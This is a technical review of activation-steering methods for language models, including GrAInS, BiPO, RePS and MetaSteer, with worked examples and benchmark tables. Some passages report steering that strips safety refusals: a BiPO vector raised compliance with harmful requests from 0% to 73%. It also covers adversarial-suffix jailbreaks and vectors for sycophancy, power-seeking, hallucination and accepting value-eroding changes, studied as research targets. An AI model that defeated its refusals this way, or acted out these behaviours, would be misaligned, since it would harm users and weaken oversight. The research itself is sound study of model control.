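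*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the difficulty to training. Next-token prediction alone does not train a model to handle a position that carries no information. Replacing a word with a baseline therefore measures both how much the word mattered and how the model responds to a kind of input that was absent from its training. The paper's solution is to train the model on masked text from the beginning, which doesn't help someone steering an existing Llama or Qwen model. The problem can affect GrAInS twice, because it uses the baseline to score the tokens and then to mask them.

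### How GrAInS builds its vector

GrAInS needs about 50 preference pairs. For each one, it applies Integrated Gradients to the difference between two log-probabilities:

f(x) = log P(preferred response | x) − log P(dispreferred response | x)

The input x is the prompt, including any image. Because attribution is linear, a token's score is its attribution for the preferred response minus its attribution for the dispreferred one. A word that makes both responses more likely by the same amount scores zero, which is appropriate because it doesn't explain the preference.

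Integrated Gradients gives one score for every number in a token's embedding. GrAInS adds these up to get a single score per token:

aⱼ = sum of the IG scores for all the numbers in token j

A token with a positive total favoured the preferred response, and one with a negative total favoured the dispreferred response. GrAInS picks the k tokens with the most positive totals and the k with the most negative. It sets k to 3 for text and to 20 for prompts with images, because images add many tokens. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, accuracy was highest at k = 3 for Llama-3.1-8B and k = 5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and fell when k was larger.

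Nguyen and colleagues checked the scores by masking tokens on TruthfulQA. Masking the most negative tokens made the models favour the preferred response much more, while masking the most positive ones had the opposite effect. The scores therefore predict at least the direction of the change.

Integrated Gradients may still pick out some odd tokens. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 25,650 responses from five models with 8 billion parameters. The first token of the prompt had the highest score in 0.1% to 37.4% of responses, depending on the model, and was among the top five in 7.4% to 80.8%. The effect was strongest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two text models that GrAInS used. The most negative scores went overwhelmingly to punctuation and other structural tokens. The paper scored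 the model's chosen answer on its own, and taking the difference between two responses, as GrAInS does, may cancel some of this. But GrAInS puts only three tokens in each set, so one or two uninformative choices would matter a great deal.

GrAInS then makes two altered copies of the prompt. In one it replaces the top positive tokens with the baseline, and in the other the top negative ones. It replaces all k at once because doing so one by one would take longer and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, has a similar effect in practice. The model processes the original prompt and both copies, and GrAInS records the last token's activation at every layer:

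δ₊ = h(prompt) − h(prompt with the positive tokens masked)

δ₋ = h(prompt) − h(prompt with the negative tokens masked)

The first difference represents what the helpful tokens contributed to the model's state just before it answers, and the second represents what the harmful tokens contributed. GrAInS takes all its activations from prompts and uses the two responses only to choose which tokens to mask, whereas CAA takes its activations at the answer.

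With 50 examples, each layer has 50 values of δ₊ and 50 of δ₋. GrAInS takes the first principal component of each set and subtracts one from the other:

v = v₊ − v₋

This is meant to strengthen the effect of the helpful tokens and weaken the effect of the harmful ones. Principal components normally have length 1, so the two components have equal weight, even if masking one set of tokens changed the activations much more than masking the other.

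The subtraction makes the arbitrary sign of a principal component more of a problem than usual. If v₋ has the wrong sign, GrAInS adds the harmful direction instead of removing it, and if both components have the wrong sign, v points backwards. The formula doesn't set the signs, so anyone who reimplements the method needs a rule for them, such as making each component point the same way as the average difference. Nguyen and colleagues found in an ablation that the principal component worked better than that average, whereas Im and Li got their best results from a difference of means.

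To steer, GrAInS adds each layer's vector at every token and applies norm rescaling:

h' = (h + λv) × |h| / |h + λv|

### One invented question

Suppose one of the 50 prompts is "Everyone knows bats are blind. Can bats see?" The preferred response is "Yes" and the dispreferred one is "No". For simplicity, the example counts each word as one token and omits punctuation and instructions.

The model gives "No" a probability of 0.50 and "Yes" a probability of 0.18, so f(x) is about −1.0. With zeros in place of all the words, f is −0.2. By completeness, the scores have to add up to −1.0 − (−0.2), or −0.8:

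| Token | Score | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.3 | Negative |
| knows | −0.5 | Negative |
| bats | −0.1 | |
| are | −0.1 | |
| blind | −0.9 | Negative |
| Can | +0.3 | Positive |
| bats | +0.2 | Positive |
| see | +0.6 | Positive |

The statement of the myth pushes the model towards "No", and the question pushes it towards "Yes". Masking the three positive tokens leaves "Everyone knows bats are blind" and three blanks, while masking the three negative tokens leaves "bats are" and the question.

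If activations had only two numbers, one layer might give these values at the last token:

| Prompt | Activation | Difference from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | (3, 5) | |
| Positive tokens masked | (2, 5) | δ₊ = (1, 0) |
| Negative tokens masked | (3, 3) | δ₋ = (0, 2) |

If two more questions give (2, 0) and (4, 0) for δ₊, and (0, 1) and (0, 5) for δ₋, then δ₊ varies only in the first number and δ₋ only in the second. With the signs set correctly, v₊ is (1, 0) and v₋ is (0, 1), so v is (1, −1). With the wrong sign for v₋, v would be (1, 1), and steering would strengthen the pull of the myth.

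Now suppose a user asks a new question, and one token has the activation (1, 7) at this layer. Steering with λ = 3 changes it to (4, 4). This reduces its length from 7.1 to 5.7, so rescaling multiplies it by 1.25, which gives a final activation of (5, 5).

### The same vector for every prompt

GrAInS uses attribution only to build the vector. At inference, it applies the same vector to every token of every prompt at a given layer, without computing gradients for the new question or looking for its influential tokens.

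The GrAInS steering formula multiplies one vector per layer by one λ, and neither depends on the prompt or the token's position. Nguyen and colleagues obscure this by criticising earlier work for applying one intervention to all tokens and calling their own approach selective and input-sensitive. Once the vectors are computed, GrAInS works like ICV, which also steers every token at every layer and rescales the result.

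Norm rescaling makes the effect vary a little with the activation. If an activation already points in the direction of v, adding λv makes it longer, and rescaling returns it to its original value. When λv is short compared with the activation, an activation at a right angle to v turns the most. This gives some protection against pushing an example that is already in the right place, the fault Im and Li found in the difference of means. But the rescaling doesn't depend on attribution, and any other steering vector could use it.

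Steering with a fixed vector is fast because it requires only one addition and one rescaling per token and layer. Running Integrated Gradients on every user's prompt would require several gradient calculations before the model produced a word. It would also require a preferred and a dispreferred response, which aren't available for a new question.

The disadvantage is that λ can't adapt to each prompt. Nguyen and colleagues say that when GrAInS fails, the steered model usually gives the same answer as before or one that is only slightly different. They suspect that a λ chosen for the average question is too small for some questions, and they leave adjusting it for each prompt to future work.

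### Results on text

Nguyen and colleagues tested GrAInS on TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and FaithEval with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods, ICV, CAA and NL-ITI. The last of these is a version of Inference-Time Intervention with non-linear probes. All the steering methods used the same 50 examples. For TruthfulQA and FaithEval, a tenth of the remaining questions served for tuning and the rest for testing. The scores are percentages of correct multiple-choice answers:

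| Model and test | No steering | LoRA | ICV | NL-ITI | CAA | GrAInS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: TruthfulQA | 34.15 | 40.67 | 39.67 | 37.04 | 44.62 | **47.37** |
| Llama: ToxiGen | 51.19 | 58.78 | 59.07 | 56.88 | 58.89 | **60.98** |
| Llama: FaithEval | 68.00 | 69.93 | 68.65 | 69.46 | 69.32 | **70.94** |
| Qwen: TruthfulQA | 51.41 | 56.87 | 53.06 | 52.95 | 56.74 | **59.85** |
| Qwen: ToxiGen | 55.04 | 59.98 | 59.72 | 60.54 | 60.01 | **62.12** |
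| Qwen: FaithEval | 59.89 | **64.96** | 63.64 | 60.38 | 62.21 | 64.77 |

GrAInS came first in five of the six rows. On FaithEval with Qwen, LoRA beat it by 0.19 percentage points, although the accompanying text describes GrAInS as consistently ahead of LoRA on all three tests.

GrAInS's headline result is a 13.22-point gain over the unsteered Llama model on TruthfulQA, where CAA gained 10.47 points. Averaged over all six rows, GrAInS improved on the unsteered model by 7.7 points, CAA by 5.4, LoRA by 5.3, ICV by 4.0 and NL-ITI by 2.9. CAA therefore achieved about 70% of GrAInS's average improvement using a simple difference of means and no attribution. GrAInS scored highest in five rows, beating the next-best method by 1.0 to 3.0 points.

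Leads of this size could partly be luck. About 690 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions were left for the test, so an accuracy near 47% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The differences between methods are probably less uncertain than that would imply, since all the methods answered the same questions, but the published scores have no error bars. GrAInS led on nearly every test with both models, which counts in its favour. Nguyen and colleagues also report that, unlike CAA, it hardly lowered MMLU scores, and that it did well on image tasks.

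The gains from steering on TruthfulQA are more impressive in one respect because the prompts already instruct the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain.

Some of the comparisons are less fair to the rival methods than they look. Nguyen and colleagues trained LoRA for only ten iterations at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is low for LoRA, so more iterations or a higher learning rate might well have improved its results. They left out the original Inference-Time Intervention and representation engineering because Im and Li had found them weaker, but Im and Li had not tested either method as published.

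Fifty examples seem to be enough for GrAInS. With Qwen on TruthfulQA, validation accuracy was 53.72% with 10 examples, 55.23% with 20, 59.13% with 50 and 59.57% with 100. If the validation questions were about as hard as the test questions, ten examples gave less than a third of the eventual gain over the unsteered model.

### Applying the idea to sycophancy

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues adapted GrAInS to study sycophancy. They took 285 MMLU questions and added a fictitious expert who asserts a wrong answer, once for each of the three wrong options. They arranged the resulting 855 prompts in six ways and tested them on five models. In 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, a larger share of the attribution fell on the text about the expert when the model gave in than when it resisted, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. In four of the five models, the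 expert's claim also received more attribution relative to the expert's credentials when the model gave in.

To build the vector, they masked the five tokens with the highest positive scores in up to 50 prompts where the model had given in. They averaged the changes in the last token's activation instead of taking a principal component, and steered a single layer. The rate of sycophantic answers fell in all 30 combinations. The largest drop was in Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct, from 96.1% to 25.1%.

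The final figure is less encouraging than it appears. In their best arrangements, four of the five models agreed with the expert between 24.3% and 25.3% of the time, about as often as a model guessing among the four options would. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally gets about 69% of MMLU questions right. If steering had only made it ignore the expert, it would have been wrong on about 31% of questions, and a third of those wrong answers would have matched the expert's claim, for an agreement rate of about 10%. A rate near 25% suggests that steering also damaged the model's ability to answer, or that the model still partly deferred to the expert.

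The published formula also adds the vector with a positive strength. Since the vector represents the effect of the tokens that led the model to give in, adding it should make the model more sycophantic. Either the formula has the wrong sign or the rate fell for a reason other than the one proposed.

### Choosing tokens by attention

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses the model's attention scores, rather than gradients, to decide which tokens matter when building a vector. It builds vectors for concepts such as a fear of marriage by comparing prompts with and without an opening instruction to play that role. Researchers usually read the activation at one fixed position near the end of the prompt. This method considers the last four tokens, which belong to the chat format and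 are the same in every prompt, and at each layer chooses the one with the highest attention to the instruction.

Success depended heavily on the token's position. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors read at the first of these four tokens steered 74.5% of the fears in the benchmark, while the other three managed between 9.3% and 12.1%. For moods, the third token was best, at 99.0%, and the first was worst, at 72.5%. Across 512 concepts, choosing the token by attention worked for 78.2%, compared with 49.3% for the fixed token used in earlier work. The best single token reached 61.3%, so a better fixed position alone would have closed about 40% of that gap.

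Davarmanesh and colleagues choose where to read the activation, while GrAInS, by Nguyen and colleagues, always reads it at the last token and chooses which input tokens to mask. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against treating attention as a substitute for attribution, because a token can also influence the output by other routes. But Davarmanesh and colleagues use attention scores only to find a good place to read the concept, and this requires no gradients, baseline or preference pairs. The results support the claim that the choice of tokens matters when building a vector, but they also raise the possibility that GrAInS loses something by reading every vector at the same position.

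## Learning the vector from preference pairs

GrAInS uses preference pairs to choose which tokens to mask, then builds its vector by subtracting activations. A researcher can use the pairs more directly by starting with a vector of zeros, adding it to the model's activations, and repeatedly adjusting it to make the preferred response more probable.

Steering methods use preference pairs in three ways. CAA subtracts the activations for the worse answer from those for the better one. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) also works without training. It chooses the candidate vector with the largest projection onto the average activation for preferred responses, then rescales it to the length of that average. GrAInS uses the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities as the target for attribution. The methods in this section train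 the vector with a loss computed on the pairs.

Training optimises what the user cares about, the vector's effect on the output, and measures that effect at every step. CAA and GrAInS both assume that adding back a difference between two recorded activations will change the output in the intended way. Their users find out whether it does only afterwards, when they tune λ.

### What the contrast adds to GrAInS

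Nguyen and colleagues tested whether attribution needs a pair at all. They replaced the difference between two log-probabilities with the log-probability of a single response and left the rest of GrAInS unchanged. The scores are accuracy on TruthfulQA and the share of preferred responses with the higher log-probability on SPA-VL, both in percent:

| Model and test | No steering | Single response | Preference pair |
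|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: TruthfulQA | 34.15 | 45.29 | **47.37** |
| Qwen2.5-7B: TruthfulQA | 51.41 | 57.02 | **59.85** |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B: SPA-VL | 40.24 | 47.32 | **48.35** |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B: SPA-VL | 53.21 | 57.19 | **58.90** |

Using the pair was better in all four cases, by 1.0 to 2.8 points, but using a single response kept 66% to 87% of the gain over the unsteered model. The single-response version used the preferred response for "positive" inputs and the dispreferred one for "negative" inputs, so it may still have learned from both. In that case, the table shows the value of combining the two responses in one formula, and a method with no bad examples might do worse.

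### Why subtraction can miss what the model writes

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that CAA is wrong to record activations at the answer letter, "A" or "B". Doing so assumes that a model whose input ends in "A" is in the state that produces the behaviour described in option A.

They checked this by letting the model continue writing after the answer letter. One question describes buried gold and asks whether to claim it secretly (A) or tell the authorities (B). They appended "A" and added CAA's wealth-seeking vector, and Llama 2 7B Chat continued with "I cannot recommend that you claim the wealth without telling anyone." For harmful requests, they found this kind of mismatch in nearly all the training examples. The model had no tendency to act on the letter in its prompt, so the activation at that letter may carry little information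 about the behaviour.

This fits the earlier result that CAA's refusal vector changed multiple-choice answers but not written ones. It gives a reason to build the vector from whole written responses. The subtraction may still be useful, because a difference between two activations can point in a helpful direction even if neither activation produces the behaviour on its own.

### From DPO to BiPO

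Cao and colleagues call their method bi-directional preference optimisation, or BiPO. It starts from the DPO loss, which compares a model in training with a frozen copy. BiPO freezes the weights of both. The "model in training" becomes the original model with v added at one layer, and the reference is the same model without v. For a preferred response y₊ and a dispreferred response y₋, the effect of the vector is:

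G(v) = [log P(y₊ | x, v added) − log P(y₊ | x)] − [log P(y₋ | x, v added) − log P(y₋ | x)]

G is positive if the vector helps the preferred response more than the other one. Putting it into the DPO loss gives:

loss = −log σ( β · G(v) )

Training changes only v, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B. The vector starts at zero, where G is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

So far the loss considers only what happens when an operator adds v. Cao and colleagues also want subtraction to produce the opposite behaviour, so at each step they draw a random sign d, either +1 or −1:

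loss = −log σ( d · β · G(d·v) )

When d is −1, training subtracts the vector, and the loss falls as the model favours the dispreferred response more. This sign flip matters because models do not respond linearly to v. If they did, subtracting v would always have the opposite effect to adding it, and the flip would change nothing. Suppose adding v gives G = 4 but subtracting it gives G = 1, so that both favour the preferred response. With β = 1, the loss is 0.02 when d is +1 and 1.31 when d is −1. Training then moves v towards a direction that favours the preferred response when added and the dispreferred one when subtracted.

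### What BiPO needs and what it achieves

Cao and colleagues used between 307 and 700 training examples per behaviour, about as many as CAA and far more than the 50 in GrAInS. Each pair is an ordinary question with two full responses. They had no suitable responses to harmful requests, so they first fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to produce them.

Training ran on a single A100 GPU, with β at 0.1 and four pairs per update. Personas such as power-seeking took 20 passes through the data. For the 642 power-seeking pairs, that is about 3,200 updates, each of which needs gradients. CAA would need only two forward passes per pair.

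GPT-4 rated the written answers of Llama 2 7B Chat on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the power-seeking vector raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.20. Adding the hallucination vector raised the average for hallucination from 1.37 to 2.64. A vector for accepting changes that would make the model less helpful, harmless and honest raised the average for that behavior only from 1.50 to 1.62.

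BiPO differed most from subtraction methods on harmful requests. The unsteered model complied with none of them, and neither adding a CAA vector nor adding a vector computed from free-form text changed that. With the BiPO vector, it complied with 73%. Adding adversarial suffixes, strings of text designed to defeat a model's refusals, to the requests raised the unsteered model's compliance to 16%. Subtracting the BiPO vector reduced this to 0%, while subtracting the CAA vector left it at 16%.

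These comparisons may partly reflect differences in vector length. Training sets both the length and the direction of a BiPO vector, whereas the length of a CAA vector simply results from the subtraction. Cao and colleagues appear to have added each vector once, without matching their lengths. A longer CAA vector might have had some effect on the harmful requests, although the mismatch in its training examples suggests it would still have done worse than the BiPO vector.

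Trained vectors also let researchers adjust the strength of a behaviour, which has made them useful outside machine learning. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a vector on 10,169 prompts to increase or reduce Llama-3.1-70B's attempts to form a relationship with the user. They used it at five strengths, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, in randomised trials with 3,534 people. In a separate study with 297 people, ratings of this behaviour rose linearly with λ, and the coherence of the text showed no significant trend. They chose a vector over a prompt because it controlled the strength of the behaviour more reliably and participants couldn't easily override it with their own instructions.

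### RePS: dropping the reference model

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, think that BiPO is too conservative for unusual behaviour. In their test, AxBench, a model must work a concept such as "terms related to apple trees" into its answer to an unrelated question. The original model assigns such an answer a very low probability. Because BiPO rewards improvement relative to that model, they suspect that it stops pushing toward such answers too early.

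A made-up example shows how this could happen. An ordinary response and a steered one, each 100 tokens long, have log-probabilities of −60 and −110 in the original model, and a vector brings both to −80. The steered response has gained 30 and the ordinary one has lost 20, so G is 50. With β at 0.1, BiPO's loss is down to 0.007, which leaves training little to reduce, even though the model is still only as likely to give the steered response as the ordinary one.

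Reference-free preference steering, or RePS, compares the log-probabilities under steering directly:

Δ₊ = w · log P(steered response) / its length − log P(ordinary response) / its length

loss₊ = −log σ(Δ₊)

Dividing by length removes the advantage of shorter responses. The weight w is the gap between the two responses in the original model, or 1 if the gap is less than 1. In the example, w is 50, Δ₊ is 50 × (−0.8) + 0.8 = −39.2, and the loss is about 39, so training still pushes the model strongly toward the steered response. The name "reference-free" is not entirely accurate because w still comes from the original model, but the loss no longer keeps the steered model close to the original.

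RePS also treats the negative direction differently. BiPO subtracts the vector and expects the reverse behaviour. For a concept like apple trees there is no obvious reverse, only its absence. RePS therefore measures how far the activation points along v and removes that part:

h' = h − [ max(0, h·v) / |v|² ] v

If v is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), while (−3, 4) stays the same because it contains none of the concept. A second loss, of the same form as the first, favors the ordinary response after this removal. During training, RePS draws λ at random from a list of positive values so that the vector works at more than one strength.

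Wu and colleagues used 72 pairs per concept, with GPT-4o-mini writing the steered responses. In the 2B and 9B models, the settings they chose amount to about 216 updates per vector, compared with BiPO's 3,200. Finding those settings took the most work, because they searched over layers, learning rates and other choices. The whole project took about 1,000 tuning runs. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap* (2026) similarly says that trained vectors in general are more complex to train, are harder to interpret and depend on more settings.

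The next table gives AxBench scores for a single vector. Each score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for concept, instruction and fluency, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. The language-modelling loss raises the probability of the steered response without comparing it to a worse one.

| How the vector was found | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
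|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Language-modelling loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | **0.756** | **0.606** | **0.892** | **0.624** | **1.230** | **1.269** |

RePS scored two and a half to four times as high as the difference of means, which is the best evidence for training the vector. Most of that improvement came from the language-modelling loss, which alone more than doubled the score of the difference of means in every column. Training on preferences with RePS added between 0.01 and 0.10. Four of those six gains are no larger than 0.05, and the best scores differed by up to that much when Wu and colleagues repeated identical runs with different random seeds. Still, RePS beat the language-modelling loss in all six columns, most clearly in the smaller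 models. A good prompt scored higher than RePS in five of the six.

BiPO scores surprisingly poorly, below the difference of means in three of the four columns. Wu and colleagues note that other researchers have also found BiPO less effective on production-sized models. But this test may have been unfair to BiPO. Wu and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08, while Cao and colleagues trained with 0.0005. AxBench also tests odd insertions instead of the personas and attitudes that BiPO was designed for. The low scores support the argument about improbable responses, but they don't invalidate BiPO's results on behaviours such as power-seeking.

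*Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (2025) trains vectors in a similar way for vision-language models, to defend them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### DPO as a push in one direction

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that ordinary DPO works much like a steering vector. If so, a vector might achieve most of what DPO does without changing the weights.

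Their argument begins with the last step of the model, where a token's score is the dot product of the final activation h with that token's output embedding e. After the softmax, the token's log-probability is:

log P(token) = h·e − log(sum over all tokens of exp(h·e))

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log P(y₊) − log P(y₋) = h·(e₊ − e₋)

The gap is linear in h. If the embeddings for "Yes" and "No" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction e₊ − e₋ is (1, −1). An activation of (2, 1) gives a gap of 1 in favour of "Yes". Adding the direction once gives (3, 0) and raises the gap to 3. For this pair of tokens, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the final activation is always parallel to e₊ − e₋.

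Raina and colleagues then looked for such a line in a 7B Llama model. They trained it with DPO on two public collections of human preferences and measured how its final-layer activations shifted on new prompts. Most shifts were nearly parallel to the average shift, with cosine similarities in the high 0.9s, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations nearly restored the original model's behaviour. Moving the original model's activations along a preference direction improved its ratings and reduced toxicity up to a point, but moving them further made the answers drift from what the user had asked.

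The algebra is correct, but as *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out, it covers only a single choice between two tokens after the same text. For two complete responses, it is exact only at the first position where they differ. After that, each response has its own preceding text and activations, so the rest of the gap no longer follows one direction.

Jafari and colleagues add that the direction depends on the tokens. One preference pair may first differ at "Yes" and "No", and another at "Sure" and "Sorry". Nothing in the formula makes those two directions similar. The formula also holds for any language model with a softmax output, regardless of how it was trained, so evidence that DPO in particular acts like a vector has to come from the experiments.

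The parallel shifts are limited evidence because they come from the final layer, where the activation mostly determines the next word. If DPO had mainly changed how the model opens its answers, the shifts might look alike even if the later text had changed in many different ways. The reversal experiment is stronger evidence, since it affected the answers themselves. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models to behave well without believing in what they do, but the geometry of a few activations can't show whether a model believes in what it does.

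Other studies only partly agree. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity* (2025) attributes the effect to small shifts spread over all the neurons in the feed-forward networks. Yet editing activations to imitate those shifts along a toxicity direction reduced toxicity more than DPO did. The blog post *alignment may be localized* reports that a low-rank approximation preserves nearly all of the effect of preference tuning, but it places that effect around the middle layers, while Raina and colleagues place it in the upper ones. It seems safer to describe the effect as a small set of directions than as a single vector.

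### MetaSteer: letting the push depend on the input

Jafari and colleagues conclude that a fixed direction is efficient but can't represent behaviour that depends on context. Their method, MetaSteer, adds low-rank matrices to the four attention weight matrices in each layer. Two of these, the query and key matrices, determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The other two determine what information it receives. The added matrices stay the same after training, but they change how tokens interact, so their effect on the activations varies with the prompt.

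These matrices are trained once per model with the standard DPO loss, on preference pairs for a large pool of concepts. The model receives the desired concept with the instruction, and a new concept needs no further training, whereas BiPO and RePS need a new vector for each concept.

On AxBench, MetaSteer beat prompting in all six models tested, which had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. The score rose from 0.97 to 1.62 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 1.53 to 1.59 in Qwen3-4B. In Gemma-2-2B, the concept rating nearly doubled, but the rating for following the user's instruction fell from 1.77 to 1.47. MetaSteer's training pairs came from a collection by AxBench's creators, which probably helped. MetaSteer beat the best existing method by 0.7 to 9.9 points on a test of making models answer in a chosen language, and the two were practically equal on a personality test.

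*DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, adapts steering to the prompt without changing any weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method uses preference data to work out which features to change for which prompts, then adjusts only features that are already active at the current token. It improved results on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

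### Is a trained vector already fine-tuning?

Critics can fairly call BiPO and RePS fine-tuning, because both need a dataset, a loss, gradients and a search for good settings. A global vector also works like a bias term, and BitFit, an established fine-tuning method, trains only bias terms. MetaSteer is even closer to fine-tuning, because it uses LoRA's formula and DPO's loss.

Wu and colleagues answer that a steering vector isn't quite the same as BitFit. BitFit's bias terms sit inside a layer, so the training signal passes through frozen weights before reaching them, which restricts how they can change. A steering vector acts on the running total between layers and can change in any direction. They are right about the mathematics, but this only distinguishes two kinds of fine-tuning. Both require training, so avoiding training isn't a reason to prefer these steering methods.

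Training only a single vector is still practical, because a vector is easy to store, scale, reverse and remove. Cao and colleagues compared BiPO with LoRA matrices trained by DPO for power-seeking and found that scaling the matrices up, down or below zero didn't give the same smooth control. However, they trained the matrices for two passes through the data instead of 20, and only in one direction, so it isn't surprising that reversing them failed.

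Wu and colleagues compared LoRA and the single vector more closely by training both with RePS and varying the strength during training. In the 2B model, LoRA scored higher, with 0.798 against 0.756 on layer 10's concepts and 0.793 against 0.606 on layer 20's. In the larger Gemma-3 models, the single vector scored higher, with 1.230 against 0.950 at 12B and 1.269 against 0.982 at 27B. They caution that a longer search for settings might have improved LoRA's scores.

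## The case for prompting or fine-tuning instead

Sceptics think that developers can already do most of what steering offers with prompts or fine-tuning. A prompt takes a minute to write and needs no vector, no choice of layer and no access to the model's activations. If a prompt isn't enough, LoRA can change the model's behaviour in different ways for different inputs, whereas a global vector adds the same change to the activations for every input. In direct comparisons, prompting usually does better than steering at making a model write about a chosen subject.

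### A steering vector is a change to a bias

Many of the operations inside a transformer multiply an input x by a weight matrix W and add a fixed list of numbers b, the bias. If an operator adds λv to the result, the vector can simply join the bias:

Wx + b + λv = Wx + (b + λv)

When steering is applied between layers, adding λv to the running total has the same effect as adding it to the bias of the last matrix in the preceding layer's feed-forward network, because the layer ends by adding that network's output to the total. Llama models have no bias there, so λv becomes the bias.

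LoRA leaves b alone and changes W:

(W + BA)x + b = (Wx + b) + BAx

The extra term, BAx, depends on the input x, so it changes with each token and prompt. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats both methods as special cases of fine-tuning and gives a general formula for the number of parameters in each. The table applies these formulas to the last feed-forward matrix in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096.

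| Method | What it adds to the output | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the matrix and its bias | ΔWx + Δb | 58,724,352 |
| LoRA with rank 16 | BAx | 294,912 |
| Steering vector | λv | 4,096 |

The equivalence is exact only if the operator adds the same vector at every token. CAA doesn't add it to the tokens of the user's prompt, and the norm rescaling in GrAInS makes the change depend slightly on the activation.

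Adding the same steering vector to every input can't correct opposite errors. Suppose a model refuses too many harmless requests and too few harmful ones. In a simplified activation with two numbers, the first is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and the second is the tendency to refuse. The model produces (1, 0) for the harmful request and (−1, 0) for the harmless one, but the developer wants (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Adding (0, 2) to both makes the model refuse both requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse neither. A rank-1 LoRA can correct both errors because it works like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. It can multiply (0, 2) by the first number, which adds (0, 2) for the harmful request and (0, −2) for the harmless one.

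The limit is strict only at the end of the network. If we ignore the final normalisation, adding a constant vector there changes the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" by the same amount on every prompt. If the vector is added after an earlier layer, the rest of the network can make its effect vary between prompts.

Some researchers therefore let the change depend on the activation. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small functions that adjust each layer's output according to its current value. On average, this method came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. The result shows that changing activations can be nearly as effective as changing weights, though it isn't evidence for constant vectors.

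Their analysis also gives cases that neither approach can handle alone. For example, a layer might output x + F(x), where F replaces negative numbers with zero, when the developer wants 2x + F(x). The target is then 3 for x = 1 and −2 for x = −1. Fine-tuning the last matrix can only rescale F(x), which is zero at x = −1, so the output stays at −1. Steering that multiplies the whole output by 1.5 gives the correct 3 for x = 1 but −1.5 for x = −1. Halving F(x) through fine-tuning and then doubling the whole output through steering gets both right. Training the weights and the steering together raised accuracy by up to 3.8% over either method alone.

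### How much a constant push can recover

In practice, constant vectors do better than this argument suggests. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each maths problem, and training rewarded the correct ones. They also trained rank-4 LoRA matrices and full models the same way. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MATH, which is harder. In each case, the training problems came from the same collection as the test problems.

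| Model and test | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: GSM8K | 0.63 | **78.91** | 76.49 | 73.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: GSM8K | 29.26 | **86.49** | 85.41 | 79.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | 1.08 | **76.49** | 74.24 | 70.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: GSM8K | 66.03 | **87.22** | 85.41 | **87.22** |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: MATH | 1.51 | 44.48 | **53.68** | 51.39 |
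| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: MATH | 28.73 | **70.44** | 69.35 | 65.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: MATH | 0.76 | **27.39** | 24.32 | 22.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: MATH | 32.51 | **52.39** | 50.40 | 50.81 |

The vectors achieved between 80% and 116% of the gain from full fine-tuning. LoRA beat them in six of the eight rows. LoRA was 1.1 to 3.1 points below full fine-tuning in seven rows, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always closes the remaining gap.

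Some of these gains probably come from format. The reward counted only boxed answers, so a correct answer written any other way scored zero. That would explain how Qwen2.5-1.5B went from under 1% to 74% on GSM8K. A follow-up from the same group, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found that the last layer's vector mostly affects the first word of the solution, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Format explains less of the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got 66% right before training and gained as much from the vectors as from full fine-tuning.

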